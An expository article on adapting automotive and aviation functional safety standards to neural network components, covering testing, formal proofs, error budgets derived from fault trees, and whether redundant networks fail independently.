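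### Testing against requirements

Tests that treat the component as a closed box are much more applicable to networks. According to Salay and Czarnecki, of the five types of unit test in Part 6, only the comparison of a design model with the code written from it does not apply to machine learning. Tests of interfaces and of memory and processor use work as before. Requirements-based tests work only for what the partial specification covers.

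Boundary tests also apply to a network, but they provide weaker evidence. Engineers would test the braking program on a level road, on the steepest grade it must handle and just to either side of each. A few tests in between can stand for all the other grades, because the program uses the same formula for them. Engineers can also choose boundaries for the detector, such as the smallest pedestrian it must find. But a detector that finds people 40 and 80 pixels tall might still miss one 60 pixels tall, because no single formula covers the range.

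TR 5469 handles this by setting conditions on the test data. If the hazard is missing a pedestrian at night, the test set has to include pedestrians at night and the reasonable variations of that situation, such as rain, umbrellas and oncoming headlights. The images of each variation must be numerous and diverse enough. The network's output should also stay stable across images that a person would group together.

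The two framings differ most over how to treat a failed test. Part 6 requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, and Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that each failure is serious at every ASIL and needs careful assessment. They accept a very low error rate in hardware but not in software, because developers can eliminate every software error on an input they already know about.

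On this reading, a detector with 40 wrong outputs on 20,000 test images has 40 serious failures. Retraining on those 40 images may remove the errors on known inputs, which is the aim of Part 6. But it gives little evidence of how many errors remain on other inputs, and the engineers would need a fresh test set to find out.

Salay and Czarnecki don't apply the strict reading consistently. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they write that the maximum acceptable error rate for a learned component depends on its safety requirements and their ASIL. If training can't bring the errors below that maximum, the surrounding architecture must handle the excess. Their adaptation of Part 6 therefore includes a numerical limit, which the original lacks for software.

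They also require checking why each test passed or failed, which an error rate couldn't replace. Suppose the detector recognises people partly by the zebra crossing under their feet. It might do very well on images from a city centre but fail on a country road. This check also requires some insight into how the network reached its output.

### Injecting faults

Engineers test the error handling in ordinary software by injecting faults, which means corrupting a value on purpose and watching what happens. For example, they might set the slope in the braking program to an impossible 400% and check that the program rejects it.

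The equivalent for a network is to change some of its weights at random. Salay and Czarnecki consider this applicable, but Henriksson objects that corrupting a random weight doesn't indicate robustness in a model with several million weights, and that engineers can't try every combination. A network with 10 million 32-bit weights has 320 million possible single bit flips and about 5 × 10¹⁶ possible pairs, which supports the second objection. Still, injecting a sample of flips seems a reasonable way to study random hardware failures, such as those cosmic rays cause in the detector's memory. It has little bearing on whether the detector would have missed the pedestrian with its memory intact.

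Henriksson suggests replacing fault injection with a method based on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it doesn't depend too much on details of the training images. Engineers normally disable dropout after training. If they leave it on and run the same image through the network 50 times, the outputs will vary. An image that the network classifies as "pedestrian" 49 times is presumably a clearer case than one it classifies that way 27 times. The variation gives an estimate of the network's uncertainty, which may well be more useful than fault injection, though the method no longer tests error handling.

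### What a proof can establish

Formal verification can do something that no amount of testing can, which is to establish a property for every input in a set, even if the set is infinite. A tiny network shows how. Suppose it decides whether to brake from two numbers, the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second. It has two neurons and a final score, and the car brakes if the score is positive:

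h₁ = max(0, v − 0.2d)

h₂ = max(0, 0.1d − 3)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 5

The written requirement is that the car must brake whenever d is between 0 and 20 and v is between 10 and 30. Over that range, v − 0.2d is smallest when v is 10 and d is 20, which gives 6, so h₁ is always at least 6. The largest value of 0.1d − 3 is −1, so h₂ is always 0. The score is therefore at least 6 − 0 − 5 = 1, which proves, without any testing, that the network brakes at every distance and speed in the range. Had the requirement extended to 40 metres, the proof would have failed at d = 40 and v = 10, where the score is −5, and the engineers would have had an example of the error.

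Verification gets harder as the number of neurons grows. In the example, each neuron was either always above zero or always at zero over the whole range. When a neuron can be either, depending on the input, a verification tool may have to treat the two cases separately, and 30 such neurons can produce about a billion combinations. Tools avoid checking most of these by calculating cautious bounds, as above, but bounds that are too cautious leave the question undecided.

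Controllers with few inputs are easier to specify as software. Salay and Czarnecki cite Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues published in 2017 and demonstrated mainly on networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons and five numerical inputs, including the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds. With so few inputs, engineers can state what the network should do over whole regions of the input space, and can aim to cover the entire space.

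The pedestrian detector has 786,432 inputs if it takes images of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each. That size makes proof difficult, and there is also no complete requirement to prove, because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers usually prove a more limited property, that the network's output stays the same for every image close to a chosen, correctly classified image. "Close" might mean that no colour value differs by more than 2 on a scale of 256.

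The number of images in such a neighbourhood has about 550,000 digits, while the number of all possible images has about 1.9 million. Proofs around 20,000 photographs would add only four or five digits to the first number. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would record. More practically, a photograph of the same pedestrian half a second later also lies outside the neighbourhood, because the movement of the legs alone changes many pixels by far more than 2.

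Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle image networks with millions of weights, though still mostly for small neighbourhoods of this kind. The tables in TR 5469 list formal proof as possible at "some level" but hardly for a whole AI application, and guarantees of stable output as difficult to extend to large networks. Faster tools would help with network size but would not provide the missing definition of a pedestrian.

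A proof of stability is also useful only if the network's original output is correct. If the network fails to detect the person in the original photograph, the same calculation can prove that it fails to detect that person throughout the neighbourhood. A proof that covers the whole range of a controller shows only that the controller meets its written requirement, and flawed requirements were behind most software-related accidents even before neural networks.

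### The parts that remain ordinary software

Almost all of these difficulties come from the weights, but the detector in the car also includes much other software. TR 5469 separates the trained model from the technology beneath it, such as mathematical libraries, compilers and machine code. Existing safety standards cover those lower layers. TR 5469 compares a model without its learned parameters to a software library or a compiler, because it contains little about the application's purpose.

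Engineers have a complete specification for the code that runs a trained network. Given the weights and an image, the computer must produce the output that the formulas prescribe. Coding rules, review, structural coverage and tests against an independent calculation are as useful here as for any other program. TR 5469 distinguishes between tools for training a network and tools for running it. It gives TensorFlow, a popular package for training networks, as an example of a commercial tool that is hard to certify. TensorRT, which converts the trained model into the program that runs in the vehicle, is certified.

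The division is less clear for conversion. To save memory and time, engineers often store the weights with fewer digits or remove the less important weights, and TR 5469 calls for careful analysis of any resulting loss of performance. A converter that works as specified could still change the output on a few borderline images, so an error rate measured before conversion doesn't strictly apply to the network in the car.

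The code before and after the network is also ordinary software. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a road-sign detector in which conventional code adjusts the brightness of each camera image, removes noise and resizes it. The same code can reject images that are too dark or too noisy and put the vehicle into a safe state. If a programmer accidentally swapped the red and blue values in this code, the network could fail badly even with good weights, but a code review would have a fair chance of catching the mistake. TR 5469 has a similar example, a warehouse robot that stops when something gets too close. A network estimates distances from camera images, then conventional code builds a three-dimensional view, checks it and stops the motor, so only the network and its direct output need new methods.

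This division works only if the network is a separate component. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki advised against letting a single network do everything from camera image to steering command, partly because any internal structure that emerges in training can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain the network. A system built that way would leave much less conventional software for Part 6 to cover.

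### Where the newer documents put learned errors

The companion document on the safety of the intended functionality became a full international standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. It treats a missed pedestrian as a performance limitation of the intended function, and a dark road or an unusual coat as the condition that triggers the limitation. Engineers look for such conditions, reduce the risk from the ones they find, and collect evidence that those they haven't found are rare enough. The standard combines a prescribed process with statistical arguments, like the one about emergency braking in its 2019 predecessor.

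ISO 21448 is less useful to the developer of the network itself. Salay and Czarnecki, writing while it was still a draft, noted that it dealt with performance limitations in the hazard analysis and in vehicle testing but not in software development, where Part 6 of ISO 26262 would need a counterpart. Five years later, Henriksson found that neither ISO 21448 nor the planned ISO/PAS 8800 explained how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning.

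ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Its scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors as sources of undesired behaviour in AI elements. ISO 26262 continues to govern random hardware faults and what Hawkins, summarising the requirements, calls "classic systematic faults". A missed pedestrian is an output insufficiency, so it falls outside both of the categories that ISO 26262 governs.

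The requirements that Hawkins reproduces are mostly about process and argument. Developers must trace each AI safety requirement to a vehicle-level requirement or to a possible cause of error, justify their choice of technology, and report the parts of the input space where the system falls short. None of these requirements sets a general error rate comparable to the 10 FIT for hardware at ASIL D. Engineers instead derive the numbers by analysing the particular vehicle. In Hawkins's example, they decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and eventually require the network to detect a sign correctly in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

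A second requirement limits false detections, apparently to less than 1% of frames without a stop sign. At 20 frames a second, a network that only just met this limit would report a non-existent sign about every five seconds. The example is therefore credible only because later software combines many frames, and the network's figure is not a vehicle failure rate in the sense of Part 5. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers need to provide process evidence and, in practice, meet numerical targets that they derive themselves. ISO marked the document "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, but the 2024 edition is still the published one.

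TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review entirely under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can achieve the necessary reduction in risk. For Class III, no sufficient methods are known. According to TR 5469, deep networks are likely to fall into Class II or III, and one of its examples puts the camera network of a self-driving car in Class II. Its tables for Class I label most of the software methods in IEC 61508 "applicable to AI technology elements", but that label does not establish that the methods are applicable to deep networks.

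TR 5469 comes very close to the hardware framing when it discusses extending the statistical assumptions for random hardware failures to AI, which it calls "a relatively novel approach". Engineers would treat the model as a mathematical function with probabilistic behaviour and use test data to calculate a confidence interval for its maximum error rate. The result holds only if the test data resemble the data the model receives in use. Probabilistic testing was already among the software techniques of IEC 61508, but it is not one of the five types of unit test in ISO 26262.

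TR 5469 recommends including rare but dangerous events in the data more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. This is a good way to find errors on unlit roads. But a test set with ten times the normal share of unlit roads no longer represents the operational profile, so engineers must reweight the results to the real proportions before quoting a failure probability.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but doesn't require any of them. Its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 specifies requirements on processes, methods, techniques and architectures, for use with the applicable safety standards. Part 3 gives examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April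 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The new work may also affect IEC 61508 itself, whose entry on AI for fault correction is under review in line with that work.

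## Setting an error budget for a network

Engineers who treat a neural network as hardware need to set a maximum failure rate for it before they can measure whether it stays below that rate. They divide the failure rate allowed for the whole system among its components, and the network's share is its error budget.

Engineers usually set an error budget with a fault tree. The tree starts from the event they want to avoid, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and works down to the component failures that could cause it, called basic events. An OR gate means that any one of several failures is enough to cause the event above it, so their probabilities add up if they are small. An AND gate means that the failures must all occur together, so their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent.

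Suppose the braking function has the ASIL D target of 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ failures per hour), and a failure of the camera, the computer or the pedestrian detector would disable it. If the calculated rates for the camera and the computer are 3 and 4 FIT, the detector's rate can be at most 3 FIT. A conventional fault tree under Part 5 of ISO 26262 would have no branch for the detector, because Part 5 counts only random hardware failures. Delseny and colleagues argue that if the software part of the standard also covered random errors, a model's acceptable error rate would belong in the system's specification, as it does for a hardware component.

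### Failures per hour and errors per image

To compare this budget with a test error, engineers have to convert failures per hour into errors per image. At 10 images a second, the detector processes 36,000 images an hour. If every wrong output were dangerous, even the full 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would allow only 10⁻⁸ / 36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³, errors per image, which is one error in 3.6 trillion images. A test error of 0.2% would exceed this limit by a factor of about seven billion.

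Most wrong outputs are not dangerous, so engineers usually count the occasions when the detector has to be right. The failure rate per hour is the number of such occasions per hour times the probability of failing on each. Delseny and colleagues assume one obstacle a minute in town and one an hour in the countryside. A detector that fails on one obstacle in 1,000 would fail 0.06 times an hour in town and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside.

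Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards*, use the same relation in the other direction. If L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D the number of demands per hour (occasions on which the component has to act), the probability P of a safe output must satisfy

P > 1 − L/D

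The formula comes from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people near machines. For SIL 3, the second-highest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, the formula requires P to exceed 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. IEC 61508 allows up to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour at that level, so the requirement fits a component that has to act about four times an hour.

The table applies the relation to the ASIL D target.

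| What counts as an occasion to fail | Occasions per hour | Permitted failure probability per occasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every image, at 10 a second | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| An obstacle in town | 60 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A demand, at four an hour | 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| An obstacle in the countryside | 1 | 10⁻⁸ |

The same hourly limit therefore produces requirements that differ by a factor of 36,000, so a failure probability means very little without its unit.

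For road vehicles, engineers also risk counting the rarity of a dangerous situation twice. Analysts already considered how often the car is in that situation when they rated exposure and assigned the ASIL. Engineers may be counting it again if they relax the detector's requirement because pedestrians rarely step into the road.

Morikawa and Matsubara apply their formula to a network that estimates distances. An output is safe if its error is within a tolerance. If the errors follow a bell curve, a failure probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ requires a tolerance of about 5.6 standard deviations, or 56 cm for a network whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm. But this calculation is valid only if the bell curve holds for errors that occur once in 40 million outputs, which an ordinary test set would not contain.

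### Pai's aircraft braking system

Pai works through a complete allocation, from the limit for an aircraft function down to the number of test images. The example is an emergency braking system that watches for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out. A network looks for a sign in each camera image. Conventional software then decides whether the network has detected the sign often enough, and reports a confirmed detection to a controller that triggers the alert.

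The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the alert is only an extra protection, and a missing alert counts as a "minor" failure. Aviation guidance allows up to 10⁻³ such failures per flight hour, which is 100,000 times the hourly target for ASIL D.

Pai adapts the system and its numbers from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), a case study led by the Technical University of Munich. The network's share of the limit is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Over a four-hour flight, that averages 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the limit for the whole function. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the per-flight limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which is in effect a limit per sign.

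Pai also corrects the fault tree, in which Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as equivalent to a loss of the alert function. An alert can also be missing when all the equipment works, because the network failed to detect the sign. The corrected tree therefore includes "sign detection malfunction" as a basic event with its own probability, alongside the hardware failures. In line with recommended practice, it omits errors in the software of the controller and the warning system, so the network is the only program in the chain with a failure probability.

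The next step is to work out how many chances the network has to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), and the network must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes decelerate the aircraft at 6 m/s². Reacting and braking take about 66 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network processes 12 images in that time.

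The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore loses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. Let p be the probability of a miss on one image, and suppose for the moment that the misses are independent. The binomial formula then gives the probability of losing the sign:

P(sign lost) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7 to 12

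Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images are missed. For k = 7, C(12, 7) is 792, so with p = 0.1 the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other five terms add 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. The total reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai treats this as the highest tolerable miss rate and sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

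A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore meet a limit of two lost signs in 10,000. The result depends heavily on how many detections are required, as the same formula shows for other thresholds.

| Detections required, out of 12 | Misses that lose the sign | Greatest tolerable miss rate per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 8 or more | 0.172 |
| 6 | 7 or more | 0.124 |
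| 7 | 6 or more | 0.083 |
| 12 | 1 or more | 0.000017 |

A low threshold makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the network reports a non-existent sign in 1% of images, again independently. If one detection were enough, the system would confirm a false sign in 11% of runs of 12 images. With a threshold of six, this would happen about once in a billion runs. Pai's calculation leaves out such errors because it assumes that nothing in view resembles a "No Entry" sign, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

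Dmitriev and colleagues calculated a tolerable miss rate of 0.19. According to Pai, they required five detections instead of six and used the Poisson distribution, while acknowledging that the binomial would be more precise. Most of the gap between 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the lower threshold, since the binomial formula gives a tolerable rate of 0.172 for five detections. With a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial formula gives about four lost signs in 10,000, twice the limit per sign. Two groups of competent engineers can therefore start from the same system and allowance and specify networks of noticeably different quality.

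### From a miss rate to a number of test images

The true miss rate is unknown, so engineers have to estimate it from a sample of images that contain signs. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from the true average. To keep the chance of an error greater than ε below δ, the number n of independent samples must satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

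Pai sets δ to 0.001, which Pai considers the same order of magnitude as the safety limit. Pai sets ε to half the difference between the required and tolerable miss rates, 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012. Dividing ln(2,000) ≈ 7.60 by 2 × 0.012² gives 26,393 samples, rounded up.

If the network misses 10% of these images, its true miss rate is almost certainly below 11.2%. At that rate, if misses are independent, the system would lose about one sign in 10,000, half the limit. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of the data, so it requires more samples than necessary. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as a less pessimistic alternative, would require only about 6,800 samples for the same ε and δ. With either method, halving ε quadruples the number of samples.

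This formula is doubtful for training data, although Pai suggests that engineers can apply the procedure there as well as to test data. Training fits the weights to the training images, so the error on those images is biased downwards, and the formula does not correct for this. Bounds that do correct for it need far more data. In an example by Delseny and colleagues, a deep network with a complexity measure of 100,000 would need around 10¹⁵ training samples to keep the difference between training error and real error near 10⁻⁵. They call the approach correct in theory but intractable in practice.

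When a bound requires too large a margin, EASA allows engineers either to constrain the training further to obtain a tighter bound or to change the system around the network. For example, they might give the aircraft a camera with a longer range, so that the network has more images in which to detect the sign. Engineers may therefore go back and forth between the fault tree and the network several times when setting an error budget.

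### When the misses are not independent

The 12 images of a sign are taken within 1.2 seconds, in the same light and against the same background. If low sun makes the sign unreadable in one image, it probably does so in the next. At a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the system would lose the sign about 5 times in 100,000 if misses were independent. If all 12 images always failed together, the same miss rate would mean losing the sign 1 time in 10, which is 2,000 times as often and 500 times the limit.

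Real networks will be somewhere between these extremes, but even a little clustering greatly raises the system's miss rate. Suppose the network misses 1% of signs in every image they appear in, perhaps because they are dirty, and misses the others independently in 9.1% of images. The overall miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the system loses slightly more than 1% of signs, about 50 times the limit. Signs that the network never detects would reach the limit on their own if they made up just one sign in 5,000.

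*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, describes when to expect each pattern. If an error is an isolated quirk of the network, so that changing a single pixel would correct the output, an error on one image barely changes the chance of an error on the next. But if the network is operating where it had few training examples, or where the task is intrinsically harder, an error on one image makes another more likely. Similarly, according to Braband and Schäbe, a network that gets one training example wrong may well get a whole set of similar inputs wrong too.

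Cima and colleagues recommend reducing the gaps in training as far as possible and then checking the average error separately under different operating conditions. For the sign detector, engineers would check the miss rate for dirty signs, low sun and wet tarmac. These checks can reveal clusters of errors only under conditions that someone thought to examine.

Pai assumes independence only to specify requirements, not to verify that a network meets them. Pai argues that random misses lie between two extremes, a network that is always right and one that consistently fails, and concludes that any network verified to meet the requirements will also meet the safety limit.

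This defence works for only some of the requirements. One requirement limits lost signs to 2 in 10,000, and a system that passes a test of it on real sequences is acceptable however its misses are distributed. But a network with a miss rate of 0.1 meets the per-image requirement even if all its misses fall on the same signs. The 0.1 figure is therefore a useful target for training the network but a poor basis for accepting it. Testing the limit on lost signs directly requires thousands of separate approaches to signs, because 12 images of one approach count as a single trial.

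Another of Pai's requirements does apply to whole sequences. It limits the proportion of misses in a run of 12 images to 0.187, which Pai obtains by adding one standard deviation to the expected number of misses and dividing by 12. This allows at most two misses, so a run of 12 misses would violate it. Read literally, though, the requirement is too strict, because a network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would have three or more in about 11% of runs.

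### Dividing an allowance between hardware and algorithm

Braband and Schäbe set an error budget for a much simpler system, their rule for sorting objects into "left" and "right". They assign the rule to SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level, which allows a system that acts only on demand to fail on up to one demand in ten. They allocate half of this 0.1 failure probability to hardware and half to the algorithm.

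The algorithm's 0.05 then has to cover two sources of trouble:

0.05 = α + 2γ

The first term, α, is the probability that the rule labels a "left" object "right", which Braband and Schäbe treat as the dangerous mistake. The rule's designers have only sample estimates of the measurements' true mean and spread, so they calculate α with unfavourable values for both. γ is the probability that a true value is worse than the unfavourable one, and it counts twice, once for the mean and once for the spread. Braband and Schäbe choose α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

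The paper leaves the reader to do the calculation for SIL 4, where the limit is 10⁻⁴ per demand. Dividing the allowance in the same proportions gives α = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. The cut-off must then be about 4.1 standard deviations from the centre of the "left" group, compared with 2.0 at SIL 1, and the designers need far greater confidence in their estimates.

Setting aside part of the budget for the limits of the training sample improves on simply inserting a test error into a fault tree. But α and γ are different kinds of probability. A mistake with probability α can occur on each demand, whereas γ is the chance that the sample was unlucky, in which case every copy of the system would be worse than claimed. Braband and Schäbe note that treating γ as a probability requires a Bayesian interpretation, in which probability measures a degree of belief and starts from a prior assumption.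 They give no reason for the equal split between hardware and algorithm. An engineer whose hardware has a calculated failure probability of 0.01 could give the algorithm 0.09.

One way to avoid needing an error budget is to have a simple conventional system with the required safety integrity level (SIL) check every dangerous decision the network makes and block it if necessary. The safety claim then depends on the conventional system, but someone has to find a check that is both simple enough and good enough.

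### The proposed rate λ_AI

Reliability engineers write a part's failure rate as λ. Henrik Putzer's λ_AI would be the corresponding figure for a learned component, and engineers could presumably enter it in a fault tree alongside the failure rates of the chips and sensors.

Putzer worked on AI at fortiss, a Bavarian research institute for software-intensive systems. The institute led the development of VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a set of German rules for the design and trustworthiness of "autonomous/cognitive systems", according to fortiss' *Artificial intelligence for sure AI quality is now verifiable*. Putzer explained the rules to medical device makers in a 2021 interview in medizin&technik, *Neuer Standard*.

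Braband and Schäbe compare λ_AI to the hazard rate in functional safety and object, with good reason, that it lacks a concise definition. For a resistor, λ is understood to mean failures per hour of operation within stated limits of load and temperature. For the sign detector, it could mean missed images, missed signs or missing alerts per hour. If the network misses each image independently with probability 0.1, it misses about 1.2 images per sign, but the system misses only 0.00005 of the signs, so two engineers could use λ_AI for figures that differ by a factor of 24,000. A usable definition would also have to specify the operational profile and which errors count.

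### Errors that differ in danger

Accuracy, the most familiar measure of a network, counts all errors equally, as the total failure probability of the four-input detector did. In an example with invented numbers, three pedestrian detectors are tested on the same 100,000 images, of which 2,000 contain a pedestrian.

| Detector | Pedestrians missed | False detections | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
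| A | 100 | 100 | 99.8% |
| B | 10 | 290 | 99.7% |
| Always outputs "no pedestrian" | 2,000 | 0 | 98.0% |

Detector A is the most accurate, but it misses ten times as many people as B. The last detector is useless, but its accuracy is still 98% because most images contain nobody. Delseny and colleagues class a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and a false detection as only major. They note that the loss functions engineers usually train with don't distinguish between the two errors.

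One remedy they discuss is to assign a cost to each kind of error and judge a network by its average cost. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false detection, A has a total cost of 10,100 and B 1,290. Engineers can also train the network to minimise this cost, which ought to make it miss fewer people. Delseny and colleagues point out that aviation defines risk somewhat differently, by the severity of an event and its probability.

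A single weighted total also lets a reduction in one kind of error offset an increase in another. A detector with 12 misses and 90 false detections has the same weighted total as B, but it overlooks two more people. Fault trees avoid this if each kind of error has its own branch. Hitting a pedestrian and causing a rear-end collision are separate hazards, each with its own ASIL, so the detector needs two budgets, and any unused allowance in one can't be transferred to the other.

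EASA asks for a measure "commensurate with the safety hazard", which can mean more than counting misses separately. Failing to detect a pedestrian on the far pavement and failing to detect a child ten metres ahead of the car each count as one miss, but only the second is likely to cause an accident. Engineers could restrict the budget to people in the car's path and within its stopping distance. The measured rate would then be much closer to the hazard in the fault tree, but fewer test images would count towards it. If only 60 of the 2,000 pedestrian images show someone in that position, a single miss changes the measured rate by 1.7 percentage points.

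## Whether redundancy works for networks as it does for hardware

A network that exceeds its error budget might still be usable if the car had a second network. Hardware engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining redundant parts that are individually mediocre. Suppose a car has two detection channels, each with its own camera, computer and software, and it brakes if either channel finds a pedestrian. If each channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 100 million (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸).

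Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a voltage spike on a shared power line. These common-cause failures occur on 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ of demands. The other failures still coincide on only about 10⁻⁸ of demands, so the total is about 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times the figure for independent channels. A third channel would hardly help if the spike reached it too. To get the total down to 2 × 10⁻⁸, the engineers would have to cut the share of failures with a common cause from 1% to 0.01%.

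In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults are independent if the channels have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding, though they add that nobody can prove this even then. These precautions don't prevent two copies of one network from both braking for the same poster, so the second channel has to contain something different.

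Morikawa and Matsubara propose using at least three different networks. ISO 26262 classes a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as a "safe fault", which needs no further safety measures. They believe that simultaneous wrong outputs from three networks could also count as a safe fault. The networks would have to use different kinds of input, or differ in model, training data and development team. The proposal depends on the networks failing independently, an assumption that software engineers have tested on ordinary programs.

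### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the results. The method was expensive, so it was used mostly in safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions again because large language models write them cheaply.

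The best-known test of the method is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 versions on a million random test cases and compared their results with a 28th program's, which they had good reason to trust.

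Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been only about 126 cases with joint failures, based on the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

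About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 coincided with failures of the first. Programs from the two universities also shared failures, so the shared failures did not come from a common teacher.

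The published counts also show how well a vote would have worked. The table gives the average over every possible set of three of the 27 versions.

| | Failures per million cases |
| --- | --- |
| One version | 702 |
| At least two of three versions, as observed | 37 |
| At least two of three versions, if independent | 1 |

Voting would have made the system about 19 times as reliable as a single version, compared with several hundred times if the versions had failed independently. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood also call the average benefit in this experiment considerable. But engineers can't tell from an average how much their own three versions will gain. The experiment also covered only one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines.

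Programs can fail together even if nobody copies anybody's mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one pedestrian in 100 is hard to detect, perhaps because of dark clothes on an unlit road. Two separately trained networks each miss 10% of the hard cases and 0.1% of the easy ones, so each misses about 0.2% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 4 joint misses per million pedestrians. But even if the networks fail independently within each group, they jointly miss 10% × 10% = 1% of the hard cases, which is 100 per million on its own. In general, the probability of a joint failure is

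P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance of the two difficulty functions

where p₁ and p₂ are the overall failure probabilities and a difficulty function gives the chance that a program of the kind in question fails on each particular input. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both, and engineers seldom know its value.

### Why experiments cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli calculate how much depends on the assumption that versions fail independently. For example, a system might take the majority vote of three versions that each fail on one execution in a million. If the versions are independent, at least two of them fail on about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² of executions, which is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour at one execution a second. If all three always failed together, the system would fail about 0.0036 times an hour, roughly 300,000 times as often.

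Showing by experiment that joint failures of two versions are rarer than 10⁻⁹ per hour is as hard as showing it for failures of the whole voted system, because any joint failure is a system failure. Suppose each version fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour and joint failures occur 10⁻⁷ times an hour. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Researchers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

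Experiments can reveal dependence between programs that fail fairly often, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't establish independence at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli also see little hope of a formula for predicting joint failures from easily measured quantities, because anyone proposing one would have to validate it at those same rates.

### Overlapping errors in networks and sensors

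Joint failures are easier to measure in neural networks than in good conventional software, because neural networks fail more often. If two detectors each miss the person in 1% of 20,000 test images, and their misses are independent, both should miss the person in about two images. If both missed the person in 40, that would show a strong overlap, and the engineers could use the measured joint failure rate of 0.2% instead of the calculated 0.01%.

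It is uncertain how far such a measurement applies to other networks. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) studies correlated model errors empirically, and its conclusions apply only to the datasets and models it examined. It leaves mathematical bounds on the correlation to future work, so engineers can't use it to look up how much the errors of their own two detectors overlap.

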